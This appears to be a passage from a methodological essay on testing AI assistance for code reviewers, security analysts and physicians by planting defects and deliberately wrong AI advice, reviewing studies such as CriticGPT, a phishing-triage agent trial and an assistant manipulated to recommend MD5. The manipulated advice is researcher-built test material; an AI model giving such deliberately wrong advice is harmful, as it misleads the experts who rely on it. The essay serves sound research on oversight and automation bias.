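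Researchers must fix the scoring rule before anyone sees the results. The rule should specify how precisely a report must identify the defect, since a reviewer can reject a bad change for the wrong reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that rejected 46 changes with planted defects, but only 44 of them because of the defect. The material also needs clean changes, because a reviewer that rejects too much can look almost perfect when scored only on the defects it catches. In the same benchmark, several models reviewed 47 planted defects and 69 clean changes, and the model that caught the most defects (46) also wrongly rejected the most clean changes (40).

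Finally, each defect should appear equally often in every arm and at every point in the session. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Khojah and colleagues used eight orders in their eye-tracking experiment, with four participants for each, and spread the faults across code with and without the AI label.

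### Manual review, ChatGPT and a simulated perfect AI

Tufano and colleagues used their planted issues to test how AI comments affect human reviewers. The 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. They completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, manual review, they had no AI. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from comments that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote these comments and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that the review was automated.

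| | Manual | ChatGPT review | Simulated perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers with ChatGPT reported significantly more issues than manual reviewers, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that manual reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The extra issues were therefore mostly minor, although the two raters agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.32).

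The finding on planted issues is less precise than the matching medians suggest. In Tufano and colleagues' regression, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost exactly the same with ChatGPT as without it, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from half to twice the odds without it. That interval is probably too narrow, because the regression doesn't account for clustering within reviews. The differences in time and confidence were not significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. There was no sign that AI saved time, but the experiment can't establish that it slowed reviewers down.

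On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT identified. (They kept a mean of 7.1 out of 8.8 per review, which is 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's percentage.) In the simulated perfect condition, they kept practically every comment. Those comments were all correct, so the result doesn't show what the same reviewers would do with wrong AI output.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI comments narrowed reviewers' attention. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had kept those and found half of the rest, just as manual reviewers found half of all the issues, they would have found about 71% rather than the 50% they did find. But ChatGPT may have found the same easy issues that people find anyway, in which case its comments would add little however carefully people read the rest.

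The lines that reviewers commented on favour the attention explanation. An individual review covered about as many lines in each condition, but reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments tended to mark the same lines. On one Java program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them had marked, while three reviewers with ChatGPT raised three. This matters for a company that uses two reviewers per change, because a second reviewer who starts from the same AI comments may add much less than an independent one. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished a manual inspection.

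Later descriptions sometimes overstate the experiment's results. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) presents it as showing that AI reviews are counterproductive, though reviewers found the same median share of planted issues with ChatGPT as without it. Tufano and colleagues say that their study may be too small and ask for replications. The experiment also used GPT-4, and a current model would probably find more than 42% of such issues, which would bring the ChatGPT condition closer to the simulated perfect one.

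### CriticGPT

OpenAI also planted bugs to test AI help for reviewers, aiming to improve the human feedback it uses in training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to critique code that ChatGPT had produced. Contractors edited subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

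Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, wrote critiques of the code, taking about 50 minutes each. Some wrote from scratch and others started from CriticGPT's comments. Raters who had a description of the bug then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that, overall, people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60%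 of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a human who read its critique agreed that there was a substantial one in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" examples. Comparing the two figures does not fairly measure the benefit to reviewers, because the 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had flagged. A critique may also persuade a reader that a sound answer is bad.

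The study's two sets of bugs show how selection can bias a comparison between humans and AI. Contractors tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts, which puts the AI at a disadvantage. A bug that the critic detects 90% of the time has only a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of passing this check, so most such bugs would be excluded. The naturally occurring bugs came from answers in which a human had already spotted the problem, which favours humans. An experiment on AI assistance should select defects by a method that depends on neither the AI under test nor unaided reviewers.

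Later work has moved towards real defects in whole software projects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and tested AI reviewers on 174 of those pull requests. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects. When GPT-5.2 could revise its own review, it found 46% of the high-severity defects but only 27% of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found just 8% of the known defects even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would badly overrate it. These models are no longer the strongest. The benchmark could provide better material for a trial like Tufano and colleagues', but it can't replace one because it doesn't include human reviewers.

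### How planted defects differ from real ones

Planted defects are sometimes too easy to find, as is often assumed, but McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were harder for humans to catch than the natural ones, and more severe. Comparing new defects with past ones, however, suggests that the new ones are easier to find. Unaided reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found a median of half the new issues, whereas Yu and colleagues' control group found 12% of the past defects on average. The participants and the code also differed, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

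Yu and colleagues tested a tool called Gherald, which does not use a language model. It shows how often a file or method has had bugs and how much experience the developer who made a change has. Reviewers who had the tool found 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for those without it. The one-sided p-value was 0.03, or about 0.06 in the more usual two-sided test. The researchers excluded 42 of the 90 people who completed the experiment, some for working unusually fast or slowly and some for saying they hadn't fully understood the tasks. If the tool affected who was excluded, the two groups were no longer comparable.

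If the AI's effect depends on the type of defect, the mix of planted defects has to match the mix in real work. Suppose AI lowers the miss rate by 20 percentage points for textbook bugs but raises it by 5 for bugs that need specialist knowledge. A trial with equal numbers of each would show a fall of 7.5 points. In a company where 80% of defects need specialist knowledge, the AI would not change the overall miss rate (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0). Publishing results for each type lets other companies calculate the effect for their own mix, if the trial has enough defects of each type.

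Another risk with public bugs is that the AI may have seen them and their fixes in training. The defects in CR-Bench-v2 and in Yu and colleagues' experiment are all public. Planting a new bug in a well-known program doesn't remove the risk, since the AI may have memorized the correct version and may detect the change. Private code is safer, as is code written after the model's training data ends. The experimenter can also check for recall by showing the AI the repaired version. If it still reports the old bug, it is probably recalling the bug rather than analyzing the code.

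Participants may also search harder because they know they are in an experiment about finding defects. Yu and colleagues told reviewers that a change might contain no defect and did not say how many there were. That is better than announcing that every file has a bug, but people in a one-hour test will still be more alert than during routine work. This extra alertness can bias the comparison even when it is present in both arms. A trial with alert participants will underestimate the AI's benefit if it mainly catches what tired people overlook, and its harm if it mainly leads people to stop reading.

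### Rare targets

Seeded experiments usually contain far more defects than normal work, and people miss more when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their participants looked for a target among other objects on a cluttered background, and missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

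Experts also miss more defects when defects are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. In that session they also worked without the clinic's interruptions, and their readings had no consequences for patients, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference.

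Much of the effect seems to come from a change in how readily people report a target, and less from any loss of ability to see it. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures a reviewer's ability to tell defective items from harmless ones as

$$d'=z(\text{recall})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reader who misses 12% and raises false alarms on 14% of harmless items has a $d'$ of 2.26. A reader who misses 30% and raises false alarms on 4% has practically the same $d'$. The second reader is no worse at telling the items apart but demands stronger evidence before reporting anything. Reporting both error rates therefore helps to show whether an AI tool improves reviewers' judgement or just makes them quicker to raise the alarm.

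Some results are easy to adjust for prevalence. If reviewers find 80% of defects and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless changes, precision is 94% when half the changes are defective and 14% when one in a hundred is. The formula, with prevalence $p$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

The adjustment assumes that $r$ and $f$ stay the same, but the prevalence effect implies that they won't. The AI's effect may change too. A tool that flags suspicious changes might lower the miss rate from 12% to 10% when defects are common, but from 30% to 15% when they are rare and reviewers have stopped expecting them.

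The direct solution is to vary prevalence within the experiment, but low prevalence requires many more reviews. Collecting 50 chances to miss a defect takes 100 reviews if half the changes are defective and 5,000 if one in a hundred is. A compromise is to randomly assign some reviewers to material with 50% prevalence and others to material with 10%, with AI and no-AI arms at both levels. If the AI's effect is similar at both levels, the result is somewhat more likely to hold in normal work. If it differs sharply, the experimenter knows not to extrapolate. Both experiments with human code reviewers used high prevalence. Every program in Tufano and colleagues' study contained at least one planted issue, and two of every three changes in Yu and colleagues' study had a known defect.

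These prevalence figures come from searching images, so the size of the effect may be different for reading code. The direction probably carries over, because a reviewer who has approved 200 harmless changes has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Seeding live work

Airport security has planted targets in live work for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message says the threat was artificial. If the screener lets the bag through, a message says what they missed. The screener then must check the bag again without the artificial image, since it might contain a real threat. The airport gets a continuous record of misses, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

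That second benefit makes the record harder to interpret. If one code change in a hundred has a serious defect and the experimenter plants a defect in one more, prevalence doubles, and the measured miss rate applies to work with planted defects. Immediate feedback also trains people, so it may gradually reduce the effect the trial is meant to measure. A trial could delay feedback until the end of each week, but only where a missed planted defect can do no harm in the meantime.

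A planted vulnerability is real code that could end up in a product, unlike a projected weapon, which exists only on the screen. For a paper on "hypocrite commits", researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, without asking them first. In 2021, the maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

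Live seeding of code or security incidents would need at least these safeguards:

- Reviewers agree in advance to receive planted items at unannounced times, and managers cannot use individual results in appraisals.
- Planted code sits in a copy of the project that cannot be released. An automatic block stops it from reaching the real one even if the reviewer approves it and every other check fails.
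- Planted incidents consist of artificial alerts and log entries, not actual attacks, and nothing that an analyst does in response can disconnect a working system.
- Someone outside the review team keeps a list of all planted items, can identify any of them at once and confirms their removal.
- Planting stops during a real emergency or a staff shortage.
- Account names, timestamps and file labels don't reveal the plant to the reviewer or to the AI.
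- If a planted item alters a genuine change or alert, the reviewer checks the genuine version again afterwards.

Planted defects take a long time to produce useful results. A team that reviews 2,000 changes a month and plants a defect in 1% of them gets 120 planted defects in six months, or 60 per arm. If reviewers miss about 20% of defects, the standard error of the difference between arms is 7.3 percentage points before allowing for clustering. The team would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points, so it could detect a disastrous tool but would probably miss the effect of a slightly harmful one.

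## Planting errors in the AI's advice

Planted defects let the experimenter count what experts miss, but they show little about how experts behave when the AI is wrong, because an accurate AI is rarely wrong. If the AI finds 95% of defects and reviewers use it on 200 defective changes, it will miss the defect in only about ten. To study how experts respond to wrong advice, researchers usually have to supply it themselves.

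### Too few natural errors

Several studies found few or no natural errors in the AI's work. Microsoft's phishing agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails that Bono collected for a trial. The vulnerability-patching pilot in *Helpful or Harmful?* looked for fake fixes, but the AI-assisted students produced none. In the live security centre that *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes, the AI assistant and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, and only one of these was a clear AI error. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that some malware also uses. The alert linked to a page about one such program as background reading, and the assistant treated the link as evidence of an infection.

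In all seven disagreements, the assistant judged the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Comparing their verdicts can't detect the worst outcome, in which the assistant wrongly clears an attack and the analyst agrees, because the two verdicts match.

Even a large collection of natural errors could mislead, because an AI probably fails more often on hard cases, which experts also miss more often without help. To avoid this, experimenters prepare a right and a wrong version of the AI's advice for each item, then randomly choose whether a participant sees the right version, the wrong version or no advice. The code or email stays the same, so any difference between the groups, beyond chance, comes from the advice.

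### Right or wrong, followed or not

With a simple verdict such as "defective" or "harmless", there are four possible results:

| | Expert follows the AI | Expert does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the expert rejects good advice |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance: the expert accepts bad advice | Correct decision |

Measuring the effect of the advice in any of these cells requires unaided experts' results on the same items. Suppose the AI wrongly clears 100 defective changes and reviewers let 40 of them through. If reviewers without AI miss 35 of the same 100, the wrong verdicts added only five misses, but if they miss 10, the wrong verdicts added 30. Likewise, reviewers who accept 90 of 100 correct warnings have gained little if they would have found 88 of those defects alone.

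An experimenter could measure the same person's unaided performance by asking for a decision before showing the advice. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance, so the experiment's findings may not apply to a tool that shows its advice immediately. Using a separate arm without AI avoids this problem.

The term "over-reliance" describes what happened without explaining why. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that it can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. A reviewer may miss a defect that the AI also missed because they trust the AI too much, but also because they spent the available time on the AI's other comments.

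### Omission and commission

Research on automation divides these errors into two types. *Trusting the Tool* defines errors of commission as following incorrect advice, and errors of omission as missing problems that the aid did not flag. An experimenter can create the conditions for an omission error by deleting a correct comment from the AI's review, and for a commission error by adding a false one. If the AI wrongly reports "no defect found" and the expert therefore misses a defect, the error counts as commission under this definition because the expert followed explicit advice. Experimenters should therefore report what the AI displayed as well as what the expert missed.

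The distinction comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, and those without it performed better and had a much higher response rate.

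A related study, *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots instead of students on a basic simulator. The pilots were experienced with computerised cockpits, and their airline-style flight scenarios included opportunities for both types of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report (omission errors) and to follow wrong instructions that other instruments contradicted (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because people can apply the training only when there is a recommendation to question. A trial of AI code review that plants only false comments could therefore make training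 look more effective than it is.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono's trial applied planted errors to security work. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, who sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The AI agent judged each email malicious or non-malicious and gave its reasons. Chance assigned each analyst to one of three arms:

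- **Control (52 analysts):** The emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** The emails that the agent had judged malicious came first, and analysts saw its verdicts, its reasons and a statement of its accuracy.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** The emails were ordered as in the aware arm, but the analysts saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI was involved.

Of the 93 emails, experts had judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. To create a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious and attached the reasons the agent had given for a similar harmless email. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the reasons for a genuine email from Microsoft 365. For false positives, Bono did the reverse. Bono checked that no detail in the borrowed reasons obviously contradicted the email, and ended up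 with ten false negatives and five false positives.

Each analyst sorted 25 emails. The agent correctly classified four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones, missed one malicious email, and wrongly flagged one harmless one, so its recall and precision were both 80%. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate, and a correctly identified malicious email counted four times as much as a correctly identified harmless one.

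| Emails | Analysts' error | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Miss | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, agent wrong (planted) | Miss | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, agent right | False alarm | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong (planted) | False alarm | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while the control group, which did not see the verdict, missed 17% of such emails. The control group is also needed to interpret the results for legitimate emails that the agent had wrongly flagged as malicious. Analysts who saw the verdict accepted it for 54% of these emails, but control analysts also judged 48% of them malicious, so the 54% alone would overstate how much analysts over-relied on the agent.

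Deferring to the agent's "non-malicious" verdicts also prevented many false alarms, because those verdicts were usually right. Aware analysts raised about three false alarms in an average queue, compared with about seven for control analysts. The aware group missed 19% of all malicious emails and the control group 18%, so the harm from the planted false negatives roughly cancelled out the benefit from the correct warnings.

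Some of the 29-point gap in misses may come from the order of the emails. Aware analysts saw the wrongly cleared email somewhere among 19 harmless ones, after the emails the agent had judged malicious, whereas control analysts could see it anywhere in the queue. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so placing the email among harmless ones could have made it easier to overlook. Comparing the aware and blind groups would isolate the effect of the verdict, because both saw the emails in the same order, but Bono's table of these errors includes only the aware and control groups.

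The gap is also based on few cases. Each analyst saw one false negative, so 46% of the aware group is about 26 people and 17% of the control group is about nine. Only ten different emails were involved, so other emails might produce a larger or smaller gap.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Bono's queue contained one wrongly cleared email for every four malicious emails that the agent identified. A different agent would produce a different mix, and reweighting the results gives an estimate for it. If $r$ is the agent's recall, then a share $r$ of malicious emails arrives with a correct verdict and $1-r$ with a wrong one. The miss rates are

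$$M_{\text{aware}}=0.12r+0.46(1-r),\qquad M_{\text{control}}=0.18r+0.17(1-r).$$

Setting them equal gives $0.29=0.35r$, so $r\approx0.83$.

| Agent's recall | Aware miss rate | Control miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 19% | 18% |
| 90% | 15% | 18% |
| 95% | 14% | 18% |

On these figures, the agent reduces misses only if it identifies more than about 83% of malicious emails. This threshold is calculated from point estimates, and Bono does not report it. It applies only to analysts who review the whole queue.

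The same calculation works for any tool. If a correct verdict lowers the miss rate by $b$ and a wrong one raises it by $h$, the AI helps when

$$r>\frac{h}{h+b}.$$

Here $h$ is 29 points and $b$ is 6. The value of $b$ is less reliable, because the benefit was not statistically significant. If the true benefit were 12 points, the threshold would fall to 71%. If there were no benefit, no agent with a recall below 100% could match the control group. A trial meant to find the threshold therefore needs enough correct advice as well as enough planted errors.

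The formula also assumes that analysts would treat a more accurate agent the same way, but they might check its verdicts less often, which would raise $h$. Bono made the false negatives from ordinary malicious emails, which the control group found no harder than the rest, but an agent's real errors may involve emails that unaided analysts also miss. If control analysts missed 40% of those emails and aware analysts missed 55%, $h$ would be only 15 percentage points. The planted errors measure the effect of wrong advice on a typical email, so an organisation would need to test a sample of the agent's real errors to learn how much damage those do.

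### Bono's conclusions

Bono's conclusion that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's verdicts applies only to malicious verdicts. Aware analysts spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which suggests they investigated them. They were far more willing to accept wrong non-malicious verdicts, as Bono acknowledges. Even for malicious verdicts, the evidence is imprecise. The six-point difference on planted false positives has a 95% interval from about 15 points fewer false alarms to 27 points more, so considerable over-reliance is still possible.

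The trial also tests an arrangement Bono calls "resolve-benign", in which the system closes every email that the agent judges non-malicious and analysts see only the rest. If the agent made no errors, analysts working this way would identify 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If its recall and precision were both 80%, and malicious emails made up 20% of the queue, they would identify 3.1 times as many. Bono calculated these figures by combining analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the others. Using the blind group, Bono attributes roughly four-fifths of the gain to the shorter queue and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

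One of the trial's questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three percentage points either side of the control group's. With an 80% accurate agent under resolve-benign, mean recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 in the control group. After adjustment for experience, the difference was −4 points (p = 0.497). Bono interprets this as showing that the productivity gains come without any loss of protection. But the 90% interval implied by that p-value runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 6, so a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin would clearly fail.

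Bono also argues that showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared has little benefit, because they tend to agree with it anyway. But aware analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. With a recall of 80%, closing all the cleared emails automatically gives a miss rate of 30% (1 − 0.8 × 0.88), compared with 19% if analysts review them. At the speeds that Bono reports, reviewing the 20 cleared emails takes a little over half an hour and catches about half a malicious email on average, so each extra one caught takes over an hour. (Bono's table gives the times per email in seconds, but they match the total for the queue only if they are minutes.) A company might reasonably decide that this is too much time to spend on ordinary phishing, but worth spending on emails sent to people who can approve large payments.

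Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40% (three from the aware group, six from the blind group and four from the control group). The rule treated the groups unequally, because an aware analyst who copied all the agent's verdicts would have scored 23 out of 25 and stayed in, while an equally careless control analyst had no verdicts to copy. Bono says the exclusions did not affect the qualitative results. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so an independent replication with published results for each email would be valuable.

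### Wrong diagnoses for trained physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial to test whether physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses would still accept its mistakes. They completed the protocol and analysis plan three weeks before the trial began. *Trust or Verify?* describes the planned trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

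The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older model. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

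| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Because the researchers altered only half the recommendations, the effect on the altered cases was probably larger than the overall effect. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the reasoning score on the altered ones fell by about 28 points. That figure includes physicians who never looked at the recommendations.

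The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, correct advice raised scores by about ten points and the partly faulty advice lowered them by less than two. If they would have scored 85%, correct advice added nothing and the faulty advice lowered scores by nearly 12 points. KAUST's seminar announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) nevertheless describes the 14-point fall as relative to unassisted physicians. A third group of physicians, working on the same six cases without AI, would have allowed that comparison.

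The effect was much larger in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, 12 of which were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. This gap also combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

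### An assistant that recommended MD5

In programming experiments, researchers can plant an error by altering the assistant itself. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, the developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5. MD5, an old algorithm for scrambling data, is unsafe for passwords because attackers can test guesses against it very quickly. The researchers also tried security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official guidelines on password storage.

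These measures improved awareness of security, but 32% of the developers who were warned about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. Each condition had about 19 developers, so the 32% may represent only about six people.

The 32% also has to be compared with how often developers make the same kind of mistake unaided. In *Replication*, which predates assistants like ChatGPT, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) gave freelancers a password-storage task. Of the 22 they explicitly asked to store the passwords securely, seven (also 32%) submitted insecure code. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but developers clearly make this kind of mistake without bad advice too. Some developers who accept an insecure suggestion might have written insecure code anyway,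 so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the suggestion made the code insecure.

A warning about AI can also work simply by reminding developers that security matters. In an earlier study, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues found that two of 20 students attempted a secure solution when nobody mentioned security, compared with 14 of 20 when primed to think about it. To separate the two effects, an experiment could give one group a warning about the AI and another a general reminder to store passwords securely.

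Unmanipulated assistants can produce the opposite result. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) let 80 freelancers choose their own AI tools for a similar task. Those asked both to use AI and to store passwords securely scored higher on security than participants who did not use AI.

### Making the errors believable

If a planted error is absurd, almost everyone will reject it, and the experiment will underestimate over-reliance. If nobody could detect the error from the material provided, accepting it isn't careless, and the experiment only shows that people believe a generally reliable source. The flight experiments avoided the second problem by leaving the correct information on other instruments.

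A useful check is to give the wrong advice to a separate group of experts who have ample time and know that something may be wrong. Most of them should be able to find the error, but not at a glance. The wrong advice should also match the correct advice in length, tone and level of detail, or participants may learn to recognise planted errors by their style. Bono's borrowed justifications help with this because the agent wrote them.

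Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes. Experimenters can collect these from test runs, or run the AI on the same item until it gives a wrong answer. A trial of a security assistant might include advice that mistakes a background link for evidence, as the live system did. A chat assistant also has to stick to the planted error when users ask follow-up questions. If the planted error is advice to use MD5, and the assistant recommends something else as soon as a developer asks whether MD5 is safe, the experiment no longer tests what the researchers intended.

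### Stated accuracy and lost trust

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy affect how closely they check it, so experimenters have to decide what to tell them. Bono told the aware group that 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of non-malicious verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly. The agent missed one malicious email in five, even though the 95% figure sounds reassuring. Both rates were possible because most emails in the queue were harmless. Analysts might have checked more carefully if Bono had given them the miss rate instead. An experiment could easily test this by randomly assigning the wording.

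*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested a fuller disclosure. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other physicians' (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the same physicians saw both the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings, the trial can't separate their effects. The case ratings seem the more likely explanation, since a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which advice to doubt.

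Planted errors can change participants' trust. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, so that they later relied on it too little. If a reviewer notices an obviously false comment on the second of 20 changes and ignores the AI from then on, neither its later errors nor its correct comments will affect the review. The AI will then look both safer and less useful in the trial than it would be in normal work.

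Dratsch and colleagues built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct. Other experimenters should consider doing the same, then planting only a few errors at random positions. They can also report results for the first error separately, since participants have not yet seen a planted mistake when they reach it. The phishing trial used only two errors per analyst, but the false positive always came before the false negative. Analysts who spotted the false positive may have been more careful by the time they reached the wrongly cleared email. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues saw errors in half their cases, and noticing one may have protected some of them from the next. Each error could therefore do more harm when errors are rare than the trial suggests.

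Planting only one error per person requires many people. With 50 analysts per arm and miss rates similar to Bono's, the difference in miss rates between arms has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Planting three errors per analyst would reduce that, but by less than tripling the number of analysts would, because responses from the same analyst are correlated and because noticing one error may make an analyst trust the AI less afterwards.

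### Consent and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent to a deception, but the experimenter can tell them beforehand that the AI's advice may contain mistakes. This is true of any AI and doesn't reveal that the mistakes are deliberate or where they are. A stronger warning would be more open but also make people more suspicious than they are at work. To measure the warning's effect, the experimenter can vary it between groups and ask everyone after the session, before revealing the deception, whether they suspected that some advice was false.

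The debriefing should identify every planted error and give the correct answer. A physician could otherwise remember a false diagnostic rule, and a developer could reuse the MD5 code in a real product. Participants should also learn that the researchers designed the errors to be convincing, and be able to withdraw their data. If participants know each other, the full explanation may have to wait until the last one has finished, because one forwarded message could spoil the rest of the trial. Such a delay is acceptable only when the cases are simulated. With a real alert or patient, someone has to correct the wrong advice before anyone acts on it.

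## Hazard analysis and other work without an answer key

Bono could plant wrong verdicts because experts had already sorted the emails into malicious and harmless. Nobody can write a complete answer key for a hazard analysis, in which engineers have to imagine what could go wrong with a system that may not exist yet.

Suppose three engineers analyse the hazards of a powered car-park gate with a sensor that detects obstructions. The first writes "the gate closes on a person". The second lists a child, a cyclist and a wheelchair user separately. The third writes that the gate closes on a person when low sun blinds the sensor. Counting entries would credit the second engineer with three hazards and the others with one each, though the third engineer's entry is the most useful. An engineer can always add more entries, but each trivial or false one takes time to check and makes the serious ones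 easier to overlook.

Experts also disagree about which possible failures to list. Shebl, Franklin and Barber studied two hospital teams that separately analysed how their wards used the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

Engineers have several methods for this work:

- In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they trace unsafe control actions, such as a "close" command sent while somebody is standing in the gateway. The controller can also be a person, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains.
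- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of the design, and might ask what happens if the gate closes with more force than intended.
- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part or step can fail and what would follow.
- In safety-case review, they check whether the evidence supports a written argument that the system is safe enough.

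Threat modelling does the same for deliberate attacks, such as somebody copying the remote control's signal.

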